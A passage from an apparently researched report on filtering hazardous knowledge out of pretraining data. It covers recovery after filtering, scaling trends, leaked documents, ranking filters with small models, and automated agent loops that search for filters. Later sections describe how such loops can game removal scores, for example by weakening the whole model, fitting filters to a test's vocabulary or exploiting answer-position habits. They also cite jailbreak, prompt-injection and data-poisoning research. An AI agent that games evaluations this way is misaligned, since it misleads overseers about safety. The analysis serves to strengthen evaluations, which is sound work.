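Rathi and Radford found that recovering the knowledge took a smaller share of the original training in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share in larger models, and noted that this contradicts the earlier result. Much of the conflict may arise because the two groups divided by different quantities when calculating that share.

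For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the share is roughly the number of tokens needed for recovery divided by the number used in pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Their largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it trained on about 30 times as many tokens. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens.

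If a model 30 times larger needs 5 times as many tokens to recover, that same behaviour would produce both published trends. Recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would fall to a sixth under the first plan, where pretraining grows 30-fold, but rise fivefold under the second, where pretraining stays the same.

The table uses both denominators for the protein models that recovered after the first checkpoint. The last column shows what the share would be if pretraining had used 20 tokens per parameter and recovery had still taken the same number of tokens.

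| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed for recovery | Share of the actual 315 billion | Share of 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

The share rises between 150 million and 650 million parameters when calculated with the actual denominator, but with the other denominator it falls as models grow, as Rathi and Radford found. The token ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the data don't show that the 3-billion-parameter model needed more text than the 650-million-parameter model. It needed more compute, but it also uses about four times as much per token.

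The last column is only an illustration, because shorter pretraining would also have changed how much the models had to recover. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter's effect on viral loss grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. With 20 tokens per parameter, the 150-million-parameter model would have trained on about a hundredth as much text. Its gap would have been much smaller, and its recovery time probably much shorter. The fall in the last column could then be less steep, or disappear.

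Roland and colleagues kept the sample for further training at about 0.5 million tokens, while the amount of specialist text in pretraining grew with the model. By their proportions, the sample equalled about a fifth of the pretraining text on each removed subject at 50 million parameters, but only 0.2% at 5 billion. Larger filtered models recovered less, as they expected given the relatively smaller sample. The trend is therefore weak evidence that larger models would resist a sample that grew in proportion to the specialist text.

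The different denominators don't explain everything. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover the knowledge with fewer tokens, because they learn more from each step. The larger models did improve faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, and between 150 million and 650 million parameters the wider gap outweighed the faster improvement. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger with a different subject or a larger model. The two groups also used different kinds of model, and only Rathi and Radford tuned the further training for each model size.

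It would help to train two pairs of models at each size within one family, one pair on a fixed number of tokens and the other on 20 tokens per parameter, and report the absolute number of tokens needed for recovery. If that number rose with size in both sets, the existing results would conflict only because they divide recovery tokens by different training totals.

### What a small model's recovery says about a large one

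If the small model started with a large gap and an unlearned model of the same size recovered just as fast, quick recovery suggests that the method hid the knowledge or left much of it in place. There is then little reason to expect better from a larger model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share of pretraining needed to undo RMU fell faster with size than the share needed to undo any of the filters. If the initial gap was small, quick recovery doesn't show how a larger model would behave, and the researcher needs a stronger unfiltered model.

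Slow recovery is good evidence that the small model lacked the knowledge. It is weaker evidence about a large model trained on the same filtered data, which might learn more from the documents that the filter missed. The ranking of methods is likely to carry over to large models better than the recovery times. In all four studies that compared them, filtering held up better under further training than safeguards added after training, although the advantage ranged from 1.5 times to more than 10 times.

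A developer also can't estimate the cost of recovery for a large model by scaling up a small model's recovery time in proportion to size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but they have more than an upper bound for only three sizes, and only one training run for each model. If a model 100 times larger than their biggest needed the same number of tokens, recovery would cost about 100 times as much, or roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which is still a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model from scratch.

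These estimates leave out the effort of finding suitable text. For viral proteins this is easy, since most of the sequences are public. If the text about a hazard is secret or scattered, collecting it could be harder than the training. A recovery test doesn't measure that difficulty, because the researcher supplies the text.

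## Reading a trend across model sizes

A test score or recovery time from one small model applies only to models of about that size. To estimate what a filter would do to a much larger model, researchers train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of several sizes and check whether the gap between them grows with size. They then have to judge how far the trend will continue.

The gap between unfiltered and filtered models can grow with model size even if the filter removes the same share of the knowledge at every size. Suppose the questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the filter removes exactly half of each model's score above that floor. If the unfiltered models score 26%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the filtered ones score 25.5%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 42.5%. The gap grows from half a point to 17.5 points only because the larger unfiltered models score further above the floor. The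 gap will tend to grow in this way in any series that starts near the floor.

### Converting loss into training compute

Text loss avoids the 25% floor, but a difference in nats is hard to compare across sizes because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert the loss into training time. They record the unfiltered model's loss on forget-domain text during training, fit a smooth curve to it, and find the step at which the curve reaches the filtered model's final loss. The compute ratio is that step divided by the step at which the curve reaches the unfiltered model's final loss, and its inverse is the compute slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the filtered model predicts the text as well as the unfiltered one, and a ratio near 0 means it does no better than a model that has barely started training.

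Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on medical text after s training steps is

L(s) = 2 + 10 / s^(1/4)

After 10,000 steps, the unfiltered model's loss is 2 + 10/10, or 3 nats. If the filtered model finishes at 3.25 nats, the unfiltered model reached that loss at step 4,096, when s^(1/4) was 8. The compute ratio is 0.41 and the slowdown is 2.4. If the filtered model finishes at 4 nats, the matching step is 625, the ratio is 0.06 and the slowdown is 16.

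The slowdown can grow even when the gap in nats stays the same. If both models train for 160,000 steps, the unfiltered model's loss falls to 2.5. A filtered model that is again 0.25 nats worse finishes at 2.75, which the unfiltered model reached at about step 31,600. The slowdown is now 5.1 instead of 2.4, because the loss curve is flatter and the same 0.25 nats takes more compute. A report on a trend should therefore give the gap in nats as well as the slowdown.

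Rathi and Radford calculate the slowdown by interpolating the unfiltered baseline's plot of loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic. They also describe the trend in another way: loss on the forget domain falls more slowly with compute when the model trains on filtered data. If the unfiltered loss at compute C is A/C^a and the filtered loss is B/C^b, setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

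If the two exponents are equal, the slowdown is the same at every model size. If b is half of a, 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. A small difference between the exponents can therefore lead to a very large predicted slowdown for the largest models, and a small error in measuring the exponents can lead to an equally large error in the prediction.

Comparing a finished filtered model with an unfiltered one partway through training also biases the estimated slowdown, probably making it too small. Training runs usually reduce the loss near the end by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. An unfiltered model halfway through its run hasn't had that reduction, so it reaches the filtered model's loss later than it would in a run planned to be short.

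### Three series of models

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, document and token filtering both slowed learning on medical text more as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold, while token removal, the version of token filtering that uses placeholders, slowed it over 7,000-fold.

Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of model size. A thirtieth of the largest model's compute would fully train a model with about 330 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 30). The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a fifth of its size.

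The same calculation for a 7,000-fold slowdown gives a model with about 22 million parameters, roughly a third the size of the smallest one in the series. No finished model was trained with so little compute, so the estimate must rely on the early part of a training run or on extending the curve below the smallest model. The slowdown from token removal was clearly very large, but the exact figure is less certain than the one for document filtering.

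Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The filtered models' training data included virology but not cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp code. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the three missing subjects fell, while the ratios on virology and general text stayed about the same. The result is therefore evidence of how filtering scales for those three subjects, but for virology it shows only that the models retained the subject when the others were removed.

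Roland and colleagues trained three models of each kind below 2 billion parameters but only one of each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so there is least evidence about random variation at the sizes that matter most for predicting larger models. This matters for interpreting GRAM, a different method of theirs that confines each subject to removable parameters. GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology at 5 billion parameters. They attribute this to an interaction between model size and the method's settings, and their chart marks where they think the correct value lies. With a single run, readers can't tell whether that explanation is right.

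Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that filtering raised the loss on viral proteins more at each larger size. They trained only one model per size for each data set, but random variation is unlikely to explain the direction of this trend. If model size made no difference and the five increases in loss differed only by independent errors of similar magnitude, the chance that each would be larger than the last is 1 in 120.

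On the harder task of ranking mutations, the model trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered model on viral mutations between the smallest and largest sizes (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On mutations in other proteins, it improved 99% as much (96% to 103%). The viral interval is wider because it is based on 31 sets of measurements, compared with 186 for other proteins. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

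The gap at 3 billion parameters, 0.124 on the correlation scale, almost exactly equals the difference between the two models' gains from 8 million parameters. The filtered and unfiltered models must therefore have ranked viral mutations about equally well at the smaller size, and the whole gap opened as the models grew. But the filtered model also improved, so the gap can grow even while that model becomes more capable on the forget domain. Someone concerned about misuse needs to know the filtered model's ability as well as the gap.

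| Study | Sizes (parameters) | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Grew with model size | Slowdown grew to about 30 (documents) and over 7,000 (token removal) |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Grew with model size | Compute ratio on the missing subjects fell with size |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Same amount at every size | Filtered model made 36% of the unfiltered model's gain on viral mutations |

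In the two language-model series, larger models also trained on more text, so the trends combine the effects of model size and amount of training text. Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, which isolates the effect of model size but leaves the larger models with more to gain from further training. Their models trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models in the same family, ESM-2. The gap was still growing when training stopped, and they expect that longer training would have increased it.

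### Why the gap might grow

Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language structure, such as common words and grammar, which it can also learn from the filtered data. They suggest that as models and data sets grow, more of the unfiltered model's improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject, which the filtered model can't learn from the remaining text.

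Suppose a small unfiltered model has a loss of 4.00 nats on cybersecurity papers and its filtered counterpart has a loss of 4.05. At a larger size, the losses are 2.80 and 3.10. Both larger models are much better at predicting English, but the unfiltered one has also learned more about cybersecurity, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30 nats.

The protein results fit this explanation, because the gap grew as the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. Results for individual tokens also give some support. When Roland and colleagues removed the parameters that GRAM had reserved for a subject, loss rose mainly on a small set of specialist tokens. A stronger check would split the loss at every model size into specialist terms and ordinary words. If the explanation is right, the filtered and unfiltered models should differ little on ordinary words at any size, and the gap on specialist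 terms should account for most of the trend.

On this account, the trend rises largely because the unfiltered models move away from the floor. It should continue as long as larger unfiltered models keep learning more about the subject and the filtered ones can't learn it from other text. It could level off once the unfiltered model has learned most of what the specialist text contains. It could also reverse if larger filtered models get better at learning the subject from documents the filter missed, or at inferring it from related subjects.

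### From a trend in loss to a trend in ability

The trends in both language-model series are trends in text loss. Rathi and Radford gave medical questions only to their largest models, and Roland and colleagues note that loss predicts task performance well but may not be a complete measure. The compute ratio matches filtered and unfiltered models by loss, so it doesn't show that the matched models have the same amount of knowledge.

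Some evidence supports treating loss as a measure of ability, but only among models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that such models have similar abilities when their pretraining loss is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Filtering changes the training data, so a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same loss on medical text may have different abilities.

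The document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was trained on much more ordinary English than an unfiltered one with 330 million, so it should predict the common words in a medical paper better. If the two models have the same average loss, the larger one must do worse on other words, probably the medical terms. It might therefore have less medical knowledge than the smaller model, but it may also reason better and work out some answers from the biology it kept. The compute ratio can't show which effect is larger.

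Task performance is hard to predict even without a filter. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, for example, an ability might appear suddenly above some size or get worse as models improved. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

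*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that choosing the measurement carefully removes some, but not all, of this irregularity. Predicting the effect of filtering is harder still, because it requires two such trends, one for unfiltered models and one for filtered models.

A sudden jump matters greatly if the dangerous ability appears only in models larger than any in the series. The protein experiments include a mild example. Mutation results were flat across the three smallest sizes, so extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted no effect at 3 billion parameters.

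If an ability depended only on loss, a filter with a fixed slowdown would delay it rather than prevent it. Suppose unfiltered models acquire the ability at 10 billion parameters and the filter's slowdown is 30, meaning a filtered model needs 30 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the filtered model would need about 5.5 times as many parameters, or 55 billion. The delay would be longer if the slowdown grew with size, and shorter if the filtered model could acquire the ability at a higher loss. This is only a rough guide, because filtering may break the link between loss and ability that the calculation assumes.

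### When a filter misses some documents

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. This could happen if larger models learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

The amount of missed text also grows with the size of the training data. Suppose a subject makes up 0.25% of the text and a filter catches 99% of it. A corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 250 million relevant tokens, and the filter misses 2.5 million. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same filter misses 250 million. A large model's filtered 10-trillion-token corpus would therefore contain as much text on the subject as a small model's unfiltered 100-billion-token corpus. The missed text is a far smaller share of the large model's data, but a larger model can learn a subject from a smaller share, as Gu and colleagues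 found with invented biographies.

#### Leakage in models with removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues tested gradient masking rather than filtering in an experiment that otherwise appears to address this concern directly. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled when training bilingual story models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, then measured how much Spanish each model still knew after they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish.

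To measure leakage, the researchers first trained ordinary models on all of the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This produced a curve showing how much Spanish text corresponds to a given loss. They then looked up each masked model's loss on the curve. One model had seen 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.7%.

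Leakage fell as the models grew. At 64 million parameters, it was between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Training on the unlabelled stories mostly changed the parameters already reserved for Spanish, so deleting those parameters removed much of what the model had learned from those stories.

A filtered model has no such parameters. It learns from every document the filter misses just as an ordinary model would, so its leakage is 100% by definition at every size. The falling trend is a reason to study gradient masking, but it doesn't suggest that missed documents matter less to larger filtered models. Shilov and colleagues suspect the opposite, citing research on data poisoning (planting malicious documents in training data) in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They infer that larger models need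 more accurate filters. However, planting one behaviour differs from teaching a field of science, so the amount of text needed could change differently with model size.

#### Wrong labels

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labeling mistakes by randomly flipping some of their token labels, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless tokens counted as medical. For each error rate, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise that to about 19%. Small increases from the lowest error rates made filtering much less effective, while further increases made less and less difference.

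The researchers could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing every token the classifier rated as even slightly likely to be medical. This caught more medical text but also deleted much more harmless text. The deletions hurt larger models less, because they could learn the harmless subjects from what remained. The stricter filters still made the models somewhat worse at everything, so a developer would have to accept that loss or train for longer.

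In an extreme case, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data and kept all the unlabelled text. The filtered 800-million-parameter models had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects targeted for removal, a slowdown of less than 1.2 times. A filter that missed half of a subject therefore had little effect on loss, even though the subject was rare and the models were small.

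Some evidence suggests that the trend does not reverse early. The document filter in the medical experiments left medical tokens in many of the documents it kept, yet its slowdown kept growing up to 1.8 billion parameters. A filter can therefore miss a fair amount of text and still become more effective as model size increases over this range. However, filters based on classifiers trained on sentence or document labels, instead of token labels, were only slightly worse overall, but their disadvantage grew with model size. Tests on small models would therefore understate the benefit of token-level labels.

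Random flips also differ from many real mistakes because they leave scattered tokens from every medical topic. A real filter might miss one topic entirely because its designers didn't think to include it. A model could then learn that topic in full while its average loss on medical text hardly changed.

A direct test would leave known amounts of the forget domain in the data, such as 0%, 1% and 5%, and train models of every size on each version. If larger models learn more from the text left in, the 5% models should start to approach the unfiltered models at a smaller size than the 1% models do. The gap between those two sizes would give some idea of where a filter that misses only 0.1% might begin to fail. The text left in should include whole topics as well as randomly chosen documents.

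### Do small models rank filters correctly?

A developer often needs to know only which of several filters is best. Tests on small models could show this even if they gave poor estimates of each filter's effect on a large model. The most extensive evidence on this comes from research on choosing the corpus that makes a model most capable, rather than on choosing a filter.

#### Comparing 25 corpora

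*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. It scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using the cloze format. For every pair of corpora, it checked whether the small models' scores predicted which corpus did better at 1 billion parameters.

Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora by training models of several sizes on each. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models. At that rate, about 60 of the 300 possible pairs would be ranked wrongly. They also tried eight ways of fitting a trend to several small sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters, but none gave better decisions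 for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

In principle, a trend can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't do. The 80% success rate suggests that such overtaking didn't change many of the final rankings. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross, but they couldn't easily tell real crossings from random variation.

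The benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute was needed to make useful predictions. Small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the final compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only models that beat chance at predicting the better corpus were partly trained ones of the largest size. Several other tests gave no useful ranking until compute passed a threshold, and then predictions improved steadily, as one would expect when small models start near the floor.

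Low variation between seeds and large differences between corpora made a benchmark more predictable. For some corpora, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tasks. A ranking of two filters that differ by less than that would be unreliable even at the target size.

Recording the probability of the right answer, instead of whether it ranked first, often made the smallest models' results more useful. On five benchmarks, including two programming tests that were otherwise too hard, these probabilities identified the better corpus more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the final compute, about as much as it takes to fully train a 10-million-parameter model. They didn't help with two mathematics tests.

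This measurement needs more care in a removal test. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the answers often worked just as well, and suggested that it may reflect how much text on the subject a model has seen. A filter could lower the probabilities of both right and wrong answers by removing the subject's vocabulary. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones should also report the right answer's share of the total.

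#### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that small models' rankings of training data also depend on how researchers train the models. They compared 23 versions of training data in more than 20,000 training runs, using models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Unlike Magnusson and colleagues, they tuned the large models' settings separately for each data set, as a developer would before an expensive run.

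With standard learning rates, the small and large models' rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation below 0.75 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). In one comparison, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same corpus, one of which had been deduplicated more strictly. When the researchers lowered the small models' learning rate to less than a third of the most common standard value, the correlation rose above 0.92.

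They explain this by looking at a single training update. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

−η × (alignment) + η² × (curvature)

The alignment term measures how well an update based on the training data also improves predictions on the test text. The curvature term measures how much of that benefit is lost when the update overshoots. Suppose data set A has an alignment of 3 and a curvature of 200, and data set B has 2 and 50. At a learning rate of 0.001, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.0028, compared with about 0.0020 for B. At 0.01, the order reverses, with B lowering the loss by 0.015 and A by 0.010. A very small learning rate makes the curvature term negligible, so the ranking reflects how useful the data is.

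Wang and colleagues recommend training small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual to make rankings more reliable. Nobody appears to have tested this advice on filtering for removal, where it could bring back the floor effect. A model trained with such small updates will probably learn less of the forget domain, which reduces the difference a filter can make. It would be safer to try two or three ordinary learning rates for each filter and check whether the filters' ranking changes.

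#### What carries over to removal

Both of these studies are about which data produces the most capable model, as is the research on task trends that Lourie and colleagues reviewed. Magnusson and colleagues did include versions of one corpus without code or without Reddit posts, and Wang and colleagues removed one source at a time from a mixed corpus. But they were testing whether rankings carried over to larger models, and they didn't measure how much knowledge of the missing source a model had lost.

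Removal methods could be easier to rank when their effects differ greatly. Token removal and document filtering had such different effects on medical text that a small change in the learning rate is unlikely to reverse their order. Rathi and Radford found token filtering more effective at every size, and Maiwald and colleagues found that their widest filter raised viral loss more than their narrowest at every size where they trained both. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few pairs with large differences. Even where the order held, the small protein models understated how much the choice of filter mattered, because the extra effect of the wider filters grew with model size.

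Filters that differ only in the rare documents they miss should be much harder to rank. A small model may learn nothing from those documents, so the filters look equally good, while a large model may learn a dangerous topic from the documents one filter missed but not from those the other missed. Poor training can also make a filter look more effective than it is. If the learning rate suits the unfiltered data better than the filtered data, the model trained on filtered data will do worse on everything, including the forget domain. Researchers should therefore compare filters only when the models perform about equally well on the retain domain.

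A version of *DataDecide* for removal could start with six filters, including some that differ only slightly. Researchers would train models on each filter's output at several small sizes and at the largest size they could afford, with more than one seed. Six filters give 15 pairs, enough for a first estimate of how often results from small models identify the filter that works better at the largest size. The largest unfiltered models would also have to learn the subject well enough for the test to separate good filters from poor ones.

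## Whether an automated loop can trust the signal

Someone who wants to compare dozens of filters could leave the work to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own. The agent would propose a filter, apply it to the training data, train a small model on what remains, and score that model on the forget and retain domains. It would then use the scores to revise the filter and repeat the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times. In the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, for example, an agent could change the keyword list, how many listed terms a document may contain, or the classifier that makes the final decision. Running that classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model, so training would use nearly all the compute in each cycle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data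 as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Small models make these experiments cheaper and faster, but they can add new errors.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a loop for removing hazardous knowledge. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) comes closest, proposing to repeat the filtering with a model trained on filtered data, an idea it calls unexplored. The argument here about removal loops is therefore an inference from filtering experiments and loops with other goals.

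Some automated loops already search for more useful training data. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that select documents from a 400-billion-token web corpus, using features such as length, repetitiveness and predictability. The researchers scored each program by training four 125-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. Each run took about ten minutes on one processor, so a search could cover 200 programs. Hugging Face built a similar system for the training data of models that handle both text and images.

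Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave general-purpose coding agents the same kind of task. The agents ran the cycle reliably, causing fewer than 10 crashes in more than 500 attempts, but they were less impressive at research. Once they had a strategy that worked, they mostly adjusted details such as the share of data from each source, a length limit or the random seed.

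### Why low scores are easy to get

In a search for removal, the agent keeps the filters that produce the lowest scores on the forget domain. A badly trained model also scores low, so any mistake that makes the model worse at answering questions looks like successful removal. Such mistakes are less of a problem in a search for capability, where the agent keeps the data that produces the highest scores. Bugs, unsuitable settings and poor data tend to lower those scores, and a badly trained model can score high only by luck.

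*Athanor* (2026) describes agents that research how to train existing models further. In one case, a deduplication step had marked every puzzle in a data set as a duplicate, and the agents found and fixed the bug. They had good reason to look, because losing the puzzles could only hurt their scores. If a similar bug in a removal loop deleted all of biology, the hazardous-knowledge score would fall, and the agent would have much less reason to investigate. The *Athanor* agents also rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. One noted that some looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

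The usual defence is to require good scores on the retain domain as well. But small models can also be at the floor on those tests. If the unfiltered model scores 26% on both hazardous biology and general science, a filter that deletes all scientific text will appear to remove the hazard completely and do no harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research may produce convincing results with critical errors that nobody detects, leaving people wrongly confident. A loop running on a model at the floor could produce such results even if the agent is honest, because the scores on both domains would look as they should.

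The closest evidence on this asymmetry comes from a different safety problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train small models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. A model can score perfectly on a jailbreak test by refusing everything, much as a model that knows nothing can score perfectly on a removal test. The researchers therefore also checked whether each model still answered harmless requests.

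On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the methods that passed closed 28.6%. On another benchmark, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The worst model complied with 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%. Without the check, the benchmark scores would have led the agents towards useless models. A removal loop would probably have the same problem, because deleting more text is an easy way to lower the hazardous-knowledge score.

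### The best of 100 useless filters

Even if nothing goes wrong in training, picking the lowest of many noisy scores makes the winning filter look better than it is. Suppose an agent tests 100 filters on the 868-question subset of WMDP-Bio, and none of them removes any relevant knowledge. Every model's true score is 26%, the same as the unfiltered model's, and the measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. On average, the lowest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, below the true score, so the winning filter's model would score about 22.3%. The unfiltered model is only one point above chance, so even a perfect filter would lower the true score by just one point, which is less than the 3.7-point drop caused by noise.

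The effect grows slowly with the number of attempts, and would be about 2.3 points for the best of 10 filters and 4.8 for the best of 1,000. In a real example, Kang and colleagues trained models on ten randomly chosen sets of 10,000 examples. The models' scores averaged 31.9, and the best was 32.5. The researchers then compared their agents, which also had ten attempts each, with that best random result instead of the average. The strongest agent's best score averaged 33.7, so about half a point of luck can't explain its whole gain.

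#### Errors that the models share

The models share some of the error in their scores because they answer the same questions and learn from mostly the same text. For instance, they might all favour the same answer letter, and that letter might be right slightly more often than chance. Shared error moves every score in the same direction, so it doesn't help one filter beat another. If half the variance in the example were shared, the best of 100 useless filters would look about 2.6 points too good instead of 3.7.

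Error shared by all the comparisons is harder to notice, and it doesn't shrink as the agent tests more filters. If the agent compares 100 filtered models with a single unfiltered model that scored 1.5 points too high by luck, every filter looks 1.5 points better than it is, and the agent might conclude that its whole approach is working. Training several unfiltered models with different seeds reduces this error, but reducing any error that comes from the test itself requires new questions.

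#### Scores below chance

Among 100 models that only guess, the lowest-scoring model would typically get about 21.3% on 868 questions. An agent that always picks the model with the lower score would choose that model over one that scored 25%, although neither has any knowledge left to remove.

In a search of this size, luck can explain a score of 21.3% but can't plausibly explain 18%. To score that low, a model has to use something connected with the right answers, or the scoring code has to misread its responses. On the full WMDP-Bio, where the longest option is right 46% of the time, a model that avoided the longest option and guessed among the other three would score 18%. It could have learned that habit from its training data without losing any knowledge of biology. The scoring code should therefore count anything below chance as chance, so that the agent gains nothing by going lower.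 It should also alert a researcher to any score that luck can't explain.

### Lowering the score without removing the knowledge

An agent that searches long enough may find filters that lower the score for reasons unrelated to the forget domain. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because the loop keeps any filter that scores well.

The simplest way to game the signal is to make the whole model weaker. A filter can do this by deleting a lot of good text or leaving a repetitive data set. Measuring the retain domain precisely and setting a limit on the acceptable loss in advance guards against this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's general capability check shows how loose such a limit can be. They rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.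 The selected methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten problems studied, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

In a removal loop, this check would be far too loose. The 6.9-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues had 18 points of headroom. A filter that made such a model 10 points worse at every kind of question would pass the check and appear to have removed more than half of the hazardous knowledge. Loss on general text measures overall weakness more precisely. A researcher can also compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one whose training was stopped early, when it was equally weak in general. If the two score the same on the forget domain, the filter has no effect specific to that domain.

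A filter can also delete the text that teaches a model to answer multiple-choice questions. Biology quizzes and textbook exercises often use this format and contain hazardous-sounding terms, so a filter aimed at biology may remove much of the model's practice with it. The passage-reading test described earlier would reveal this, as would multiple-choice questions on a harmless subject. Giving every model the same practice questions before scoring can make up for the lost practice.

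Finally, an agent can fit its filter to the test's vocabulary. If it knows which topics the questions cover, or works them out from how the score responds to each change, it could delete documents that use the test's terms and keep documents that explain the same methods in different words. It could also ignore hazardous topics that the test leaves out. To check for this, a researcher needs questions that other people wrote about other parts of the subject, and hazardous papers that experts selected without using the filter. A filter that only fits the test will do much better on the test than on this new material.

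A removal loop could also check the filter's keyword list against the test questions and flag a list that follows them too closely. Kang and colleagues' system runs a similar check on training sets, rejecting any that overlap with the test, because copying it would be an easy way to raise the score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that large gains on one benchmark can barely carry over to others. They had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks and again found almost no average improvement on benchmarks the agents hadn't worked on. In their main experiments,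 agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the best methods did carry over to new ones.

### A better classifier and a worse filter

An agent could avoid most of the training compute by judging a filter on how accurately it sorts documents. Chen and colleagues, in the Anthropic filtering study, show why this would be risky. They compared several ways of detecting CBRN content, including a prompted large model, a fine-tuned small one, a simple word-based classifier and a list of names associated with the hazard. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions from a version without safety training, and the harmless ones were the model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

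The prompted model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But using the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the hazardous score after pretraining, while adding the prompted model as a second step slightly raised it. An agent that ranked classifiers by F1 would have preferred the prompted model, even though adding it stopped the filter from working.

Besides the mismatch between artificial and real documents, Chen and colleagues suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, while fine-tuning lets a classifier learn from examples. The way they made the documents is another reason for caution, because a classifier that is good at recognising answers to WMDP questions may not be good at finding the scattered web pages and papers from which a model learns those answers.

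The model-training results also involved some selection. The 33% reduction comes from one of several thresholds tried for how harmful a document had to be before the filter removed it. Selecting from a handful of thresholds probably exaggerates the reduction only slightly, but an agent that tried hundreds of combinations of classifier and threshold would need a fresh test to know how much of its best result was real.

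### What automated researchers have achieved

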